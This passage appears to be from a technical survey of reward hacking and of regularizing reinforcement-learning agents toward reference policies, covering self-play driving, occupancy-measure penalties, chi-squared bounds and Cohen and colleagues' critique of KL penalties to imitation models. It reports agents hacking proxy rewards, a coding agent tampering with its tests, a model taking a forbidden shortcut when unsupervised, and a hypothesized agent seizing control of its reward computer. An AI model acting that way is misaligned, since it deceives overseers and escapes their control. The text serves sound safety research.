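Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the experiment with 20 billion steps of self-play instead of 140 million, and with a reward of −1 for crashing or leaving the road. With 30 minutes of human data, the policy caused a collision in 0.7% of scenes with recorded people, compared with 2.1% for plain self-play and 1.6% for an imitation model trained on 52 days of recordings. Its at-fault collisions were also less severe, with 2.0% changing the car's speed by more than 15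 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% for plain self-play.

The reference policy drove poorly on its own. When it controlled one car among recorded human drivers, it reached the goal without incident only 37% of the time, while the policy trained with it did so 97% of the time. Plain self-play also reached 97%, but it took an average of 38 steps, compared with 64 for the policy trained with the reference, because it rushed, cut in and squeezed through gaps. Training with the human data corrected this. On the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the at-fault rate rose to 2.6% with the 30-minute reference and 4.9% without it.

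Both studies penalize KL(τ ‖ π), the reverse of piKL's direction. As the coding example showed, this direction adds little penalty for new behaviour that is rare under the reference, so it preserves human habits better than it prevents non-human ones. Jacob and colleagues used both directions, in different games, and did not find the choice critical, but they were aiming for human-like play, not trying to exclude rare behaviour.

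*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh et al., 2025) uses the same KL direction as piKL, with a much larger model of human driving as the reference. On a benchmark that scores similarity to recorded traffic, its policy got 0.741, against 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.716 for Cornelisse and Vinitsky's method. Removing the reward for reaching the goal did not lower this score. With a small reference model that scored only 0.636, the trained policy got 0.732. Chang and colleagues describe the reference as a "soft prior" and not a target for direct imitation.

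Simulated cars can learn to drive well without human data. Gigaflow, a self-play system with nine hand-tuned reward terms, reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu in Estonia and got much worse results. They penalized cars for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars drove round it through the oncoming lane. These cases made up about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. They propose an extra penalty for driving through the junction on red. They have not found a general rule for giving way at a stop line that a program could check, so they suggest learning that behaviour from human data. Nobody has tested whether a human reference would have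 stopped cars from driving round the line at red lights.

### Why the method worked in these cases

People have left records of competent behaviour in the same situations that the policies faced. In driving, 30 minutes of these records were enough because the same few skills recur constantly, though self-play also needed many realistic starting scenes. With the 30-minute reference, the at-fault collision rate was 14% with 10 starting scenes and 0.7% with 50,000.

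The rewards were also nearly right. Diplomacy agents trained on the game's own score, and driving agents were rewarded for reaching a destination without crashing, which is most of what people want from a driver. Cornelisse and Vinitsky acknowledge that the rest of the true reward is missing and that they rely on imitation to supply it, without proof that it can. In both domains, strange behaviour tends to lose points because it confuses the other players or drivers, so the reward and the reference mostly favour the same behaviour and a weak penalty is enough. A coding agent that can earn more by tampering with its tests is rewarded for behaviour that is rare under the reference, so the penalty has to counteract the reward.

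Finally, a failure meant only a lost game or a simulated crash, so the researchers could report averages and accept the remaining failures. An at-fault collision in 0.7% of nine-second scenes is about one every 21 minutes of driving, which is a good result in a simulator but would be intolerable on a road.

Open-ended tasks may lack all three conditions. There are plenty of records of ordinary programming, but few of people doing things no one has done before. The reward is usually a rough proxy, and an agent with access to real systems can do damage with no fixed limit. The lack of a nearly right reward is the most serious gap, because the work on Diplomacy and driving never tested the penalty against a large reward error.

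### Looking human and being permitted

Similarity to people is a poor measure of whether behaviour is acceptable. In Cornelisse and colleagues' comparison, the imitation model trained on 52 days of recordings had the highest realism score, 0.755 against 0.725 for regularized self-play, but it caused more than twice as many collisions. Chang and colleagues found that the benchmark used for these scores gave a lower score to a car that drove straight on, without leaving the road, where the recorded driver had turned into a car park. When sensor noise made a recorded car appear to crash, policies that repeated the crash scored higher.

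Diplomacy separates the two ideas more cleanly because it has a rulebook. A unit has about 26 valid orders on average, and every agent had to choose from that hard list. The human reference only made some legal moves more likely than others. One expert noticed that Diplodocus-Low made moves that were stronger than a person's and that no one would expect from a person, though all of them were legal. Betraying an ally is also legal, and human players do it often enough to have a name for it, a "stab". In the driving experiments, penalties or removal from the scene discouraged crashes, and the reference mostly influenced how the agents drove. The reference did not have to exclude forbidden behaviour by itself in either domain, but a coding agent has no complete rulebook, so a human reference used on its own would also have to prevent test tampering.

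## Comparing single actions or whole outcomes

Most of the penalties described so far compare what the trained policy and the reference would do in the same situation, without accounting for how often each policy gets into that situation. Diplomacy games and nine-second traffic scenes are too short for this to matter much, but it can matter a lot over thousands of steps.

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the problem with the blood-glucose simulator from Pan and colleagues' tests. A controller reads the glucose level of a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes and sets the insulin dose. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, while the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. One trained policy gave doses close to the reference's at every step, only a little lower on average, but its patients' typical glucose levels were far outside the healthy range.

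Suppose, as a simplification, that a patient's shortfalls in insulin just add up. The reference's doses vary randomly around 10 units with a standard deviation of 1, and the new policy's doses average 9.9. The KL divergence is 0.005 nats per dose, too little for anyone to notice in a single dose. After 2,500 doses the average shortfall is 250 units, while the reference's random variation adds up to a standard deviation of about 50. The shortfall is therefore five standard deviations, which the reference would reach less than once in a million runs. Measuring the total divergence, here 12.5 nats, would reveal the drift, as it does for long replies from a language model.

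### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy records how often it visits each situation and takes each action there:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E_π[ Σ_t γ^t · 1{s_t = s and a_t = a} ].

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, γ gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes μ_π sum to 1. A policy's return is J(π, R) = Σ μ_π(s, a) · R(s, a). Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same return under every reward function, including the true one, which nobody wrote down.

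Action-distribution regularization penalizes the divergence between π(· | s) and π_ref(· | s), averaged over the steps of an episode. Occupancy-measure regularization penalizes the divergence between μ_π and μ_ref.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty that compares single actions can guarantee an improvement in true reward. In their counterexample, an agent starts in a good state and eventually moves permanently to a bad one, but the proxy reward ranks the bad state higher. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the reference policy leaves the good state with probability 1% per step. A policy that leaves with probability 2% diverges from the reference by only 0.004 nats in that state, but it raises the discounted share of time spent in the bad state from a half to two-thirds. With γ closer to 1, the same construction gives a smaller divergence and nearly the same harm.

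A limit on every step does bound the drift, but weakly. *SAT* (2026), a method for training several language models that work together, uses the bound

change in state visits ≤ ( 2γ/(1 − γ) ) · √(δ/2),

where δ is the largest KL divergence in any state and the change, summed over all states, is at most 2. With γ = 0.99, guaranteeing that no more than a tenth of the visits move elsewhere takes a δ of 0.000002 nats. *GUI-Libra* (2026) uses a similar bound for agents that operate graphical interfaces.

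### Chatbots and agents

For a chatbot that gives one reply to one prompt, the two kinds of regularization are the same. The prompt comes from a dataset, so the policy can't influence which situations it meets, and the prompt's probability cancels in the ratio of the two occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the KL versions also agree when each token counts as a separate action, provided the divergences are summed, not averaged. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so a text's frequency depends on the probability of every step toward it.

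They expect the two to differ once language models train on long conversations and tool use. How much the two differ depends on what counts as a state. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) describes multi-turn training in which the state contains everything written so far and the KL penalty covers the whole trajectory. Each state still has only one history, and the probabilities of the outside world's responses cancel, so the two remain equal.

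Comparing transcripts differs from comparing outcomes when the state is the condition of the world, such as the files on a server. Many transcripts lead to the same files. A KL penalty on transcripts penalizes differences in wording and in the order of the work, whereas an occupancy measure over files ignores them. The divergence over files can never exceed the total divergence over transcripts, so a tight limit on transcripts is safer than the same limit on files. But an agent can use up most of that limit on harmless differences of style, and designers who loosen it for that reason also give the agent more room to do real damage.

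### A guarantee from correlation

The first section described a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward over what the reference does. The exact definition puts both rewards on a common scale. For a proxy R_p and a true reward R,

r = E_ref[ ( (R_p − J(π_ref, R_p)) / σ_p ) · ( (R − J(π_ref, R)) / σ_R ) ],

where the average runs over the reference's occupancy measure and σ_p and σ_R are the standard deviations of the two rewards there. Any r above zero qualifies. A reward model learned from data usually will. If its mean squared error on the reference's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, Laidlaw and colleagues show that r is at least 1 − ε.

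Now write G for the trained policy's gain in true reward over the reference, divided by σ_R, and G_p for its gain in proxy reward, divided by σ_p. Reward hacking, by their definition, means that G is negative. Their main theorem is

G ≥ (1/r) · ( G_p − √( (1 − r²) · χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref) ) ).

G_p is the gain the designers can see. The square root is the most that this gain could overstate the true one. It shrinks to nothing as r approaches 1 and grows with the distance from the reference, which the chi-squared divergence measures:

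χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref) = Σ (μ_π − μ_ref)² / μ_ref.

The theorem also requires that the policy never do anything the reference never does.

The proof uses the error e = Z_p − rZ, where Z_p and Z are the two standardized rewards. Under the reference, e has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². The difference G_p − rG is the sum of e · (μ_π − μ_ref) over all states and actions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(1 − r²) · √χ². Chi-squared appears because we know only the error's mean and variance under the reference, and chi-squared is the distance that limits how far the average of such a quantity can shift between the reference and the policy.

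Suppose r = 0.8 and the policy's proxy gain is 1 standard deviation. With a χ² of 1.5, the true gain is at least 0.33. With a χ² of 4, the bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference.

The bound doesn't favour poor proxies, despite the factor 1/r. G_p can never exceed √χ², and the bound is positive only if G_p is more than 60% of that maximum for r = 0.8, or about 92% for r = 0.4. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that for every r between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy beats the reference on both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive. The theorem therefore gives designers a way to avoid hacking, but doesn't guarantee that they can improve on the reference.

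Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation r:

G ≥ r · G_p − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − G_p² ).

In the first example, the sharper bound raises the guaranteed gain from 0.33 to 0.38. The two bounds are positive in exactly the same cases, so the sharper one changes the size of the guaranteed gain but not whether a gain is guaranteed.

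### How KL and chi-squared treat rare behaviour

Chi-squared charges for each behaviour according to the probability ratio minus 1, as conservative Q-learning does, while KL uses the ratio's logarithm.

The difference is large for the coding agent that fixes a program honestly 30% of the time under its reference policy. The table shows the most it can tamper with its tests under three limits, each just loose enough to allow an honest fix every time.

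| Limit | Reference tampers 1 time in 10,000 | Reference tampers 1 time in a million |
|---|---|---|
| KL budget of 1.2 nats | 18% | 11% |
| Chi-squared budget of 2.3 | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| Ratio cap of 3.3 | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

As tampering becomes less likely under the reference policy, the ceiling that a chi-squared budget puts on its probability falls with the square root of the reference probability. This is faster than the ceiling falls under a KL budget, but slower than under a cap on the probability ratio, where it falls in proportion to the reference probability.

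A fixed chi-squared penalty is still finite. If the reference policy tampers once in 10,000 tries, a policy that always tampers receives a penalty of 100 times the penalty weight, compared with 9.2 times for KL. Tampering will still be optimal if the proxy error is large enough to outweigh that penalty.

### Estimating the divergence

Nobody can compute an occupancy measure exactly in a realistic environment. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Their algorithm, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), repeats these steps:

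1. Run the current policy and the reference, and record the states and actions of each.
2. Train the discriminator d(s, a) to give high values to the current policy's records and low values to the reference's. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs ln( μ_π / μ_ref ).
3. Estimate χ² as the average of exp(d) − 1 over the current policy's records.
4. Subtract ( λ/√χ² ) · (exp(d) − 1) from the proxy reward of each record.
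5. Update the policy on the adjusted reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

The theorem suggests a weight of λ = σ_p · √(1 − r²), which requires a value for r. In practice, the researchers tried a range of weights.

The exponential makes training unstable, so they clipped the discriminator's contribution to the reward and excluded the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating χ². Training broke down without clipping, but changing the clipping limit tenfold in either direction made little difference to the scores. However, clipping caps the penalty for the rarest behaviour, which χ² was supposed to penalize most.

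### Results in five environments

The experiments covered traffic, pandemic control, glucose control, a chatbot and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the grid, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered. The chatbot's proxy was a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter model stood in for the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with each combination of penalty and weight, using five random seeds. The table gives the median true reward at the best weight for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

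| Environment | No penalty | Reference | Action KL | Action χ² | Occupancy KL | Occupancy χ² | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as action | same as action | not run |
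| Tomato grid | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The occupancy columns compare states and actions together. In glucose control, a penalty on actions prevented the disaster but did no better than the reference policy. The occupancy penalties closed more than 80% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. Nearly all of that improvement came from comparing outcomes instead of actions, since occupancy KL did almost as well as occupancy chi-squared.

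In the traffic simulation, the action penalties worked nearly as well, probably because parking on a ramp is already a strange action for a driver who could merge. In the pandemic simulation, every method did far worse than training on the true reward. Staying close to past lockdown policies kept the agent from doing anything terrible, but it also prevented the agent from improving much on those policies.

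For the chatbot, the main advantage of chi-squared was that it was easier to tune. Nine weights were tested for each penalty, and the trained models beat the reference at five of them with chi-squared and at two with KL. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, compared the trained models' replies with the reference's. Across the five seeds, the chi-squared models won 52% to 54% of the time and the KL models won 12% to 54%, so one KL model had hacked the proxy even at the best weight. The "true" reward was only a better proxy, and the researchers found that enough optimization could hack it too.

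The table's results also favour every method, because the best weight for each was chosen by true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer without the true reward can't choose this way. The choice matters, since in glucose control a chi-squared occupancy weight five times the best one scored −113.3, well below the reference policy.

Liu and colleagues also object that ORPO updated its discriminator only a few times per round, so the discriminator's estimates were poor and the trained policies still visited states the reference policy never did. Those visits fell sharply when the discriminator was trained much more. Liu and colleagues then trained policies on their own worst-case bound and chose the weight by worst-case return, which requires no access to the true reward. These policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO's. However, the researchers excluded runs that entered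 states unknown to the reference policy, because the worst case there has no limit, so the comparison doesn't cover the most dangerous behaviour.

### When no penalty weight works

A penalty on occupancy also has to let good behaviour through. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether any weight could do both jobs in four gridworlds:

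- In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upward, but a cell at the bottom pays a spurious bonus.
- In Absent Supervisor, the shortest path crosses a forbidden cell, and the agent loses reward for using it only when a supervisor is present.
- In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every tomato look watered.
- In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch turns the observed reward for delivering a rock from −1 to +10, though the designers still want diamonds.

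For each seed, they trained three policies. The safe policy learned in a version of the environment without the exploit and then stopped learning. The hacking policy trained on the observed reward, and the intended policy trained on the true reward. They estimated each policy's occupancy measure from 1,000 runs and scored it as J(π) − λ · D(μ_π ‖ μ_safe), where J is the observed return and D is either the KL divergence or the square root of the chi-squared divergence. They then looked for a positive λ at which the intended policy scored higher than both of the others.

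When the hacking policy earns more and lies farther from the safe one, as one would expect, the two requirements combine into

(J_intended − J_safe) / D_intended > (J_hacking − J_safe) / D_hacking.

The intended policy must earn more observed reward per unit of divergence than the hack. Suppose it earns 2 more than the safe policy at a divergence of 2, while the hack earns 20 more at a divergence of 5. The intended policy outscores the hack only if λ is above 6, but the safe policy outscores the intended one at any λ above 1.

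The table shows the percentage of ten seeds for which a suitable λ existed. The researchers turned the learned values into policies in two ways. "Softmax" chooses actions with higher values more often, and "ε-greedy" takes the highest-valued action but has a 5% chance of choosing at random instead.

| Policy type | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
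|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Even where every seed had a λ that worked, the λ may have differed between seeds. Chi-squared regularization did somewhat better than KL regularization, but neither ever worked in Rocks and Diamonds.

The test ranks three finished policies and does not run ORPO, which might have found a fourth. The result is consistent with the theorem, since a heavy enough penalty still prevents the hack by keeping the agent near the safe policy. But it shows that the penalty can also stop the agent from learning anything more. Laidlaw and colleagues had more success in their tomato grid partly because their reference was a policy trained on the true reward, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step. That reference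 was already close to the intended behaviour, whereas Opryshko and colleagues' safe policies often had much more to learn.

In Rocks and Diamonds, the recommended weight λ also gives no protection if the reference never touches the switch. The proxy and the true reward then agree on everything the reference does, so r = 1 and the formula gives λ = 0. The only protection left is the theorem's requirement that the policy never do anything the reference never does, which is a hard limit on the policy's support.

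Opryshko and colleagues propose filtering what the agent learns from instead of penalizing distance from a reference policy. When a new experience brings a surprising reward, their method trains two copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It scores both copies using the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if learning from it lowers the score. In the four gridworlds and three simulated robots, the method did about as well as training on the true reward.

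The method needs no safe reference policy, but it does need initial data free of hacking. Without that data in Box Moving, it hacked like an ordinary agent. It therefore still relies on trusted examples, which now shape the agent's judgement of what is worth learning. In Tomato Watering, the method worked only with a model of the world that the bucket could not distort. In five of the seven tasks, freezing the reward model after the initial training worked as well, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the clean data.

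Clean data may be hard to get when the agent is a language model. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested such models in text versions of the same kind of gridworld without training them on the task. In Absent Supervisor, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden one, because it took the forbidden shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. In Tomato Watering, it averaged 13.3 and 3.4. The prompts did not explain the rules, so some of this behaviour was due to ignorance. But a reference policy made from such a model would regularly visit the forbidden cell, and an occupancy penalty would treat those visits as familiar.

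## When the reference is a learned imitation of people

Nobody can look up the probability that a trusted programmer or doctor would take a given action, so people themselves can't serve as a reference policy. Designers instead train a model to predict people from records of what they did, and use that model as the reference. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that a strong optimizer can exploit the difference, even if the people are trustworthy and the predictor is as careful as a predictor can be. Their argument has five steps:

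1. The reference is only a prediction of what the trusted people would do.
2. In a situation unlike any in the records, a careful predictor has no evidence against many acts that the people would in fact never commit, so it has to give those acts some probability.
3. It should give more of that probability to acts with a simple description, because a careful reasoner prefers simple explanations.
4. Earning nearly the highest possible reward has a simple description, roughly "do whatever scores best".
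5. When something new happens, the optimizer can therefore switch to that behaviour. The switch adds a limited amount to the KL divergence, however long the behaviour lasts.

This is a problem only if earning near-maximal proxy reward is itself dangerous, a claim Cohen and colleagues take from earlier theoretical work. If an agent receives its reward as a signal on a computer, the surest way to keep the signal at its maximum is to take control of the computer and stop anyone from taking it back. Cohen and colleagues therefore think a safety constraint must at least keep the agent from earning near-maximal reward.

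### Close to the imitation, infinitely far from the person

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality. If two towns are each within ten miles of a third, they are within twenty miles of each other. KL divergence has no such property, as the earlier example of a person who never performs some act showed. Cohen and colleagues state it with coins. Suppose the trusted person is a coin that never lands heads, the imitation lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the trained policy copies the imitation exactly. The three divergences are:

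- KL(trained policy ‖ imitation) = 0
- KL(person ‖ imitation) = ln(1/0.995), or 0.005 nats
- KL(trained policy ‖ person) = infinity

Ordinary training of an imitation model makes the KL divergence of people's behaviour from the imitation small, and a KL penalty makes the divergence of the optimized policy from the imitation small. Neither limits the divergence of the policy from people's behaviour. For example, if the imitation produces heads 0.5% of the time, an optimizer rewarded for heads with a KL budget of 1 nat can raise this to about 30%.

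### The one-time cost of switching

A Bayesian predictor assigns weights to many hypotheses about how people behave and uses the weighted average of their predictions. After every action, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the action, then rescales the weights.

Suppose one hypothesis is that programmers behave as they always have until their project receives its millionth bug report, and then do whatever makes the tests pass. No record from before the millionth report can count against this hypothesis, because until then it makes the same predictions as the hypothesis that programmers never change. It therefore keeps its initial share of the weight, say one part in a million.

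When the millionth report arrives, an optimizer starts doing whatever makes the tests pass. Suppose the strange hypothesis starts at odds of one in a million, and each of the optimizer's actions is certain under it but has a probability of one in ten under the others. The first few actions add about 2.3 nats each to the penalty, but each one also raises the odds of the strange hypothesis tenfold. After six actions the odds are even and the total penalty is 13.1 nats. From then on the reference predicts the bad behaviour, so all later actions together add only 0.7 nats, which brings the total to its limit of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats.

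Theorem 1 in the paper makes this general, using an idealized predictor called Solomonoff induction. The hypotheses are all those that a computer program could express, and a program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more. K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces or recognizes x. Let ξ be the Solomonoff imitation of people, h the history so far, U the function the agent maximizes, and E an event that has just happened for the first time. For any target value v below the best value achievable, some policy π has a value above v, as ξ predicts it, and satisfies

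KL(π ‖ ξ) < Δ bits, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K( v · ξ(h) ) + d.

The divergence covers the rest of the agent's life, and one bit is 0.69 nats. The paper's formula divides by log 2, but the proof allows multiplying by it, which gives a tighter bound. The constant d is the length of a fixed piece of code, which Cohen and colleagues describe as a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements.

The proof builds the strange hypotheses on purpose:

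1. Write a program that searches for a policy worth more than v and then follows it.
2. For every hypothesis in the mixture, make a copy that behaves identically until E happens and then runs the search program. The copy is at most Δ bits longer, so it starts with at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight.
3. Until E happens, the copy and the original make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
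4. When E happens, the copies together hold at least 2^−Δ of all the weight, and they all predict the same reward-seeking behaviour.
5. ξ therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The log-ratio never exceeds Δ bits, so its average, the KL divergence, can't either.

The proof bounds the ratio itself, so a ratio cap of 2^Δ or more would also allow this policy. A cap of 10 over the agent's whole life would allow it in full only if Δ were below 3.3 bits, and would otherwise limit its probability to at most 10 · 2^−Δ. A KL budget slightly too small for the complete switch is much less strict, because it still lets the policy switch most of the time.

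The oddest term is K(v · ξ(h)). The search program needs the number v · ξ(h) to know when to stop, because it can only approximate Solomonoff's predictions. Specifying that number to within about 1% takes some 7 bits for the leading digits, plus another 20 to 30 bits for the exponent if the predictor gave the whole history a probability near 2^−1,000,000. Cohen and colleagues note that a pattern in how well the reference predicts could shorten this description.

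### Why more data barely helps

Theorem 1 contains no term for the amount of data, so a larger record of human behaviour does not by itself close the gap. More experience matters mainly because it uses up simple unprecedented events, which makes K(E) larger. By Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity.

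The proof considers events of the form "it is now step T". Such an event is always new when it happens, and its complexity is about that of the number T, which can be very low even when T is large. After a million steps, the next power of two is 2^20, and a program can specify it with little more than the number 20. After a million million steps, the next is 2^40. Writing 40 in binary takes one more digit than writing 20, so a millionfold increase in experience raises the complexity of this kind of event by only about one bit, or 0.7 nats.

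A real language model probably has no hypotheses about step 2^40. Cohen and colleagues give self-driving cars as a practical parallel, whose developers have enormous datasets and still keep meeting road conditions the data don't contain.

### A teacher who stops talking

To see whether anything like this happens in a real model, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned an agent with Mixtral-8x7B, which had learned only to predict text, as its reference. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

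The agent had a KL budget for each episode, which rose gradually from zero to 10 or 20 nats during the first half of training. One output of its network set how much of the remaining budget to use on the next token. The researchers trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher's line is blank, the student tends to send a blank line back, which the classifier scores as neutral, so each exchange earns 0.5. The agents with a budget of 20 nats used much of it early to establish mutual silence, after which staying silent used almost none. They also changed from double to single line spacing, because shorter exchanges fit more rewards into an episode, and this too used the budget roughly once. The agents with 10 nats didn't have enough to change the spacing or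 make every reply blank, but they used nearly all of their budget moving toward silence and had moderate success.

Longer episodes did not weaken the effect. Doubling the length from 256 to 512 tokens with the same total budget halves the average divergence per token. Blank replies were still about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch.

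GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often the less optimized of the two policies won.

| Pair | Less optimized policy "better" | Less optimized policy "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mixtral against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Original Mixtral against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

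The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can steer a text predictor into simple behaviour for a small initial penalty. It doesn't test step 4 of the argument, that reward-seeking incurs only a small penalty because it is simple. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward. The trigger also differs from the theorem's, where something new happens in the world. Here the agent created the unusual situation itself by leaving a few lines blank.

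It is also uncertain whether the agents exploited a gap between Mixtral and real people. Cohen and colleagues argue that 10 nats corresponds to one conversation in 22,000, and that teachers can't plausibly be silent that often in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". They are guessing about the training data, which they did not measure. A model trained on web text has presumably also read worksheets and script templates in which one speaker's lines are blank, and predicting more blank lines is correct for those documents. Either way, the KL budget did not keep the teacher talking.

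### How far the theorem reaches

Solomonoff induction is not computable. Cohen and colleagues reply that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there is a warning about systems that come closer to that ideal. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, defend the idealization by arguing that large neural networks also prefer simple explanations, and cite several studies of this. But the proof needs more than a preference for simplicity. It requires a mixture that contains a reward-seeking copy of every hypothesis, and nobody has looked for such copies in a language model.

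The size of the constant d also matters. If the search code took 1,000 bits, the bound would be at least 693 nats, and the theorem would prove nothing about a budget of 10 or 20 nats. It would still be a concern for an agent with a fixed allowance per token. At 0.01 nats per token, the allowance reaches 693 nats after 69,300 tokens, which is not many for an agent that works continuously, and the agent can keep all of it unused by copying the reference until the trigger arrives. The theorem therefore gives more reason for concern about limits per token or per step that add up without end than about a small, fixed total.

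The bound also doesn't estimate the actual penalty for the switch. The high-reward policy with the smallest penalty might be a crude exploit, such as the teacher's silence, with a much shorter description than a general search. It might also be a policy that no practical training algorithm would find.

This argument is consistent with *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), although the two appear to conflict. Cohen and Hutter reject the idea, which they attribute to Krueger, that an imitator will come to act optimally because "accomplish X" is simpler than "accomplish X as a human would". They object that it would be "curiously cumbersome" to model people as ordinary in most situations and as perfect optimizers in a few special ones. The copied hypothesis in the proof of Theorem 1 is almost exactly that cumbersome model, but its weight matters. A hypothesis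 with a weight of 2^−40 almost never affects what a pure imitator does, while an optimizer can search for it and act on it every time with a KL divergence of 28 nats from the imitator. On this view the danger comes from putting an optimizer on top of the imitation.

### A pessimistic imitator that asks for help

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose replaces the average over hypotheses with the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives. It comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator works as follows:

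1. Rank the hypotheses by weight. Keep a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it, where α is a very small number.
2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, ask the person to choose the action, and learn from the answer.

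The table applies this to the coding agent. Suppose three equally weighted hypotheses about a programmer remain, and the first is true.

| | Honest fix | Failure | Tampering | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 (true) | 30% | 70% | 0 | – |
| Hypothesis 2 | 35% | 64% | 1% | – |
| Hypothesis 3 | 25% | 74% | 1% | – |
| Bayesian average | 30% | 69.3% | 0.7% | 0 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 25% | 64% | 0 | 11% |

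An agent can always tamper while staying within 5 nats of the average, but any finite limit on divergence from the pessimistic imitator rules out tampering entirely. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a change from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". If the true hypothesis is among those kept, the pessimistic probability of every action is at most the true one, and lowering a reference's probabilities can only raise the divergence from it. Any policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within b nats of the people, a guarantee that the failure of the triangle inequality had ruled out.

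The true hypothesis stays among those kept forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. So α has to be well below w, which the designers must somehow estimate. The help requests become rarer with time, in the sense that

E[ Σ θ_t³ ] ≤ |A| · α^−3 · ( 24/w + 12 ),

where θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions. A finite sum of cubes still allows endless requests. If θ_t fell as 1/√t, for example, the sum would be finite and the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

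Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tried the method on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and each client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching the right frequencies. The imitator started with 531,441 hypotheses about the travel agent, with α set to 10^−14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client quit, and the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or in about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps that called for a recommendation.

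The proven bounds are far weaker than this performance. With equal starting weights, the right-hand side of the formula is about 2 × 10^50. A companion theorem shows that events very unlikely under the person stay unlikely under the imitator, but with these numbers it constrains the imitator over the 32,768 steps only when the person's probability of the event is below about e^(−6×10^19). The guarantee is useful for acts that people would never commit, but practically useless for acts they would commit very rarely.

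The guarantee also requires that the hypotheses include the true description of the person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this infeasible in many realistic settings, though they find it plausible that a good approximation would be enough.

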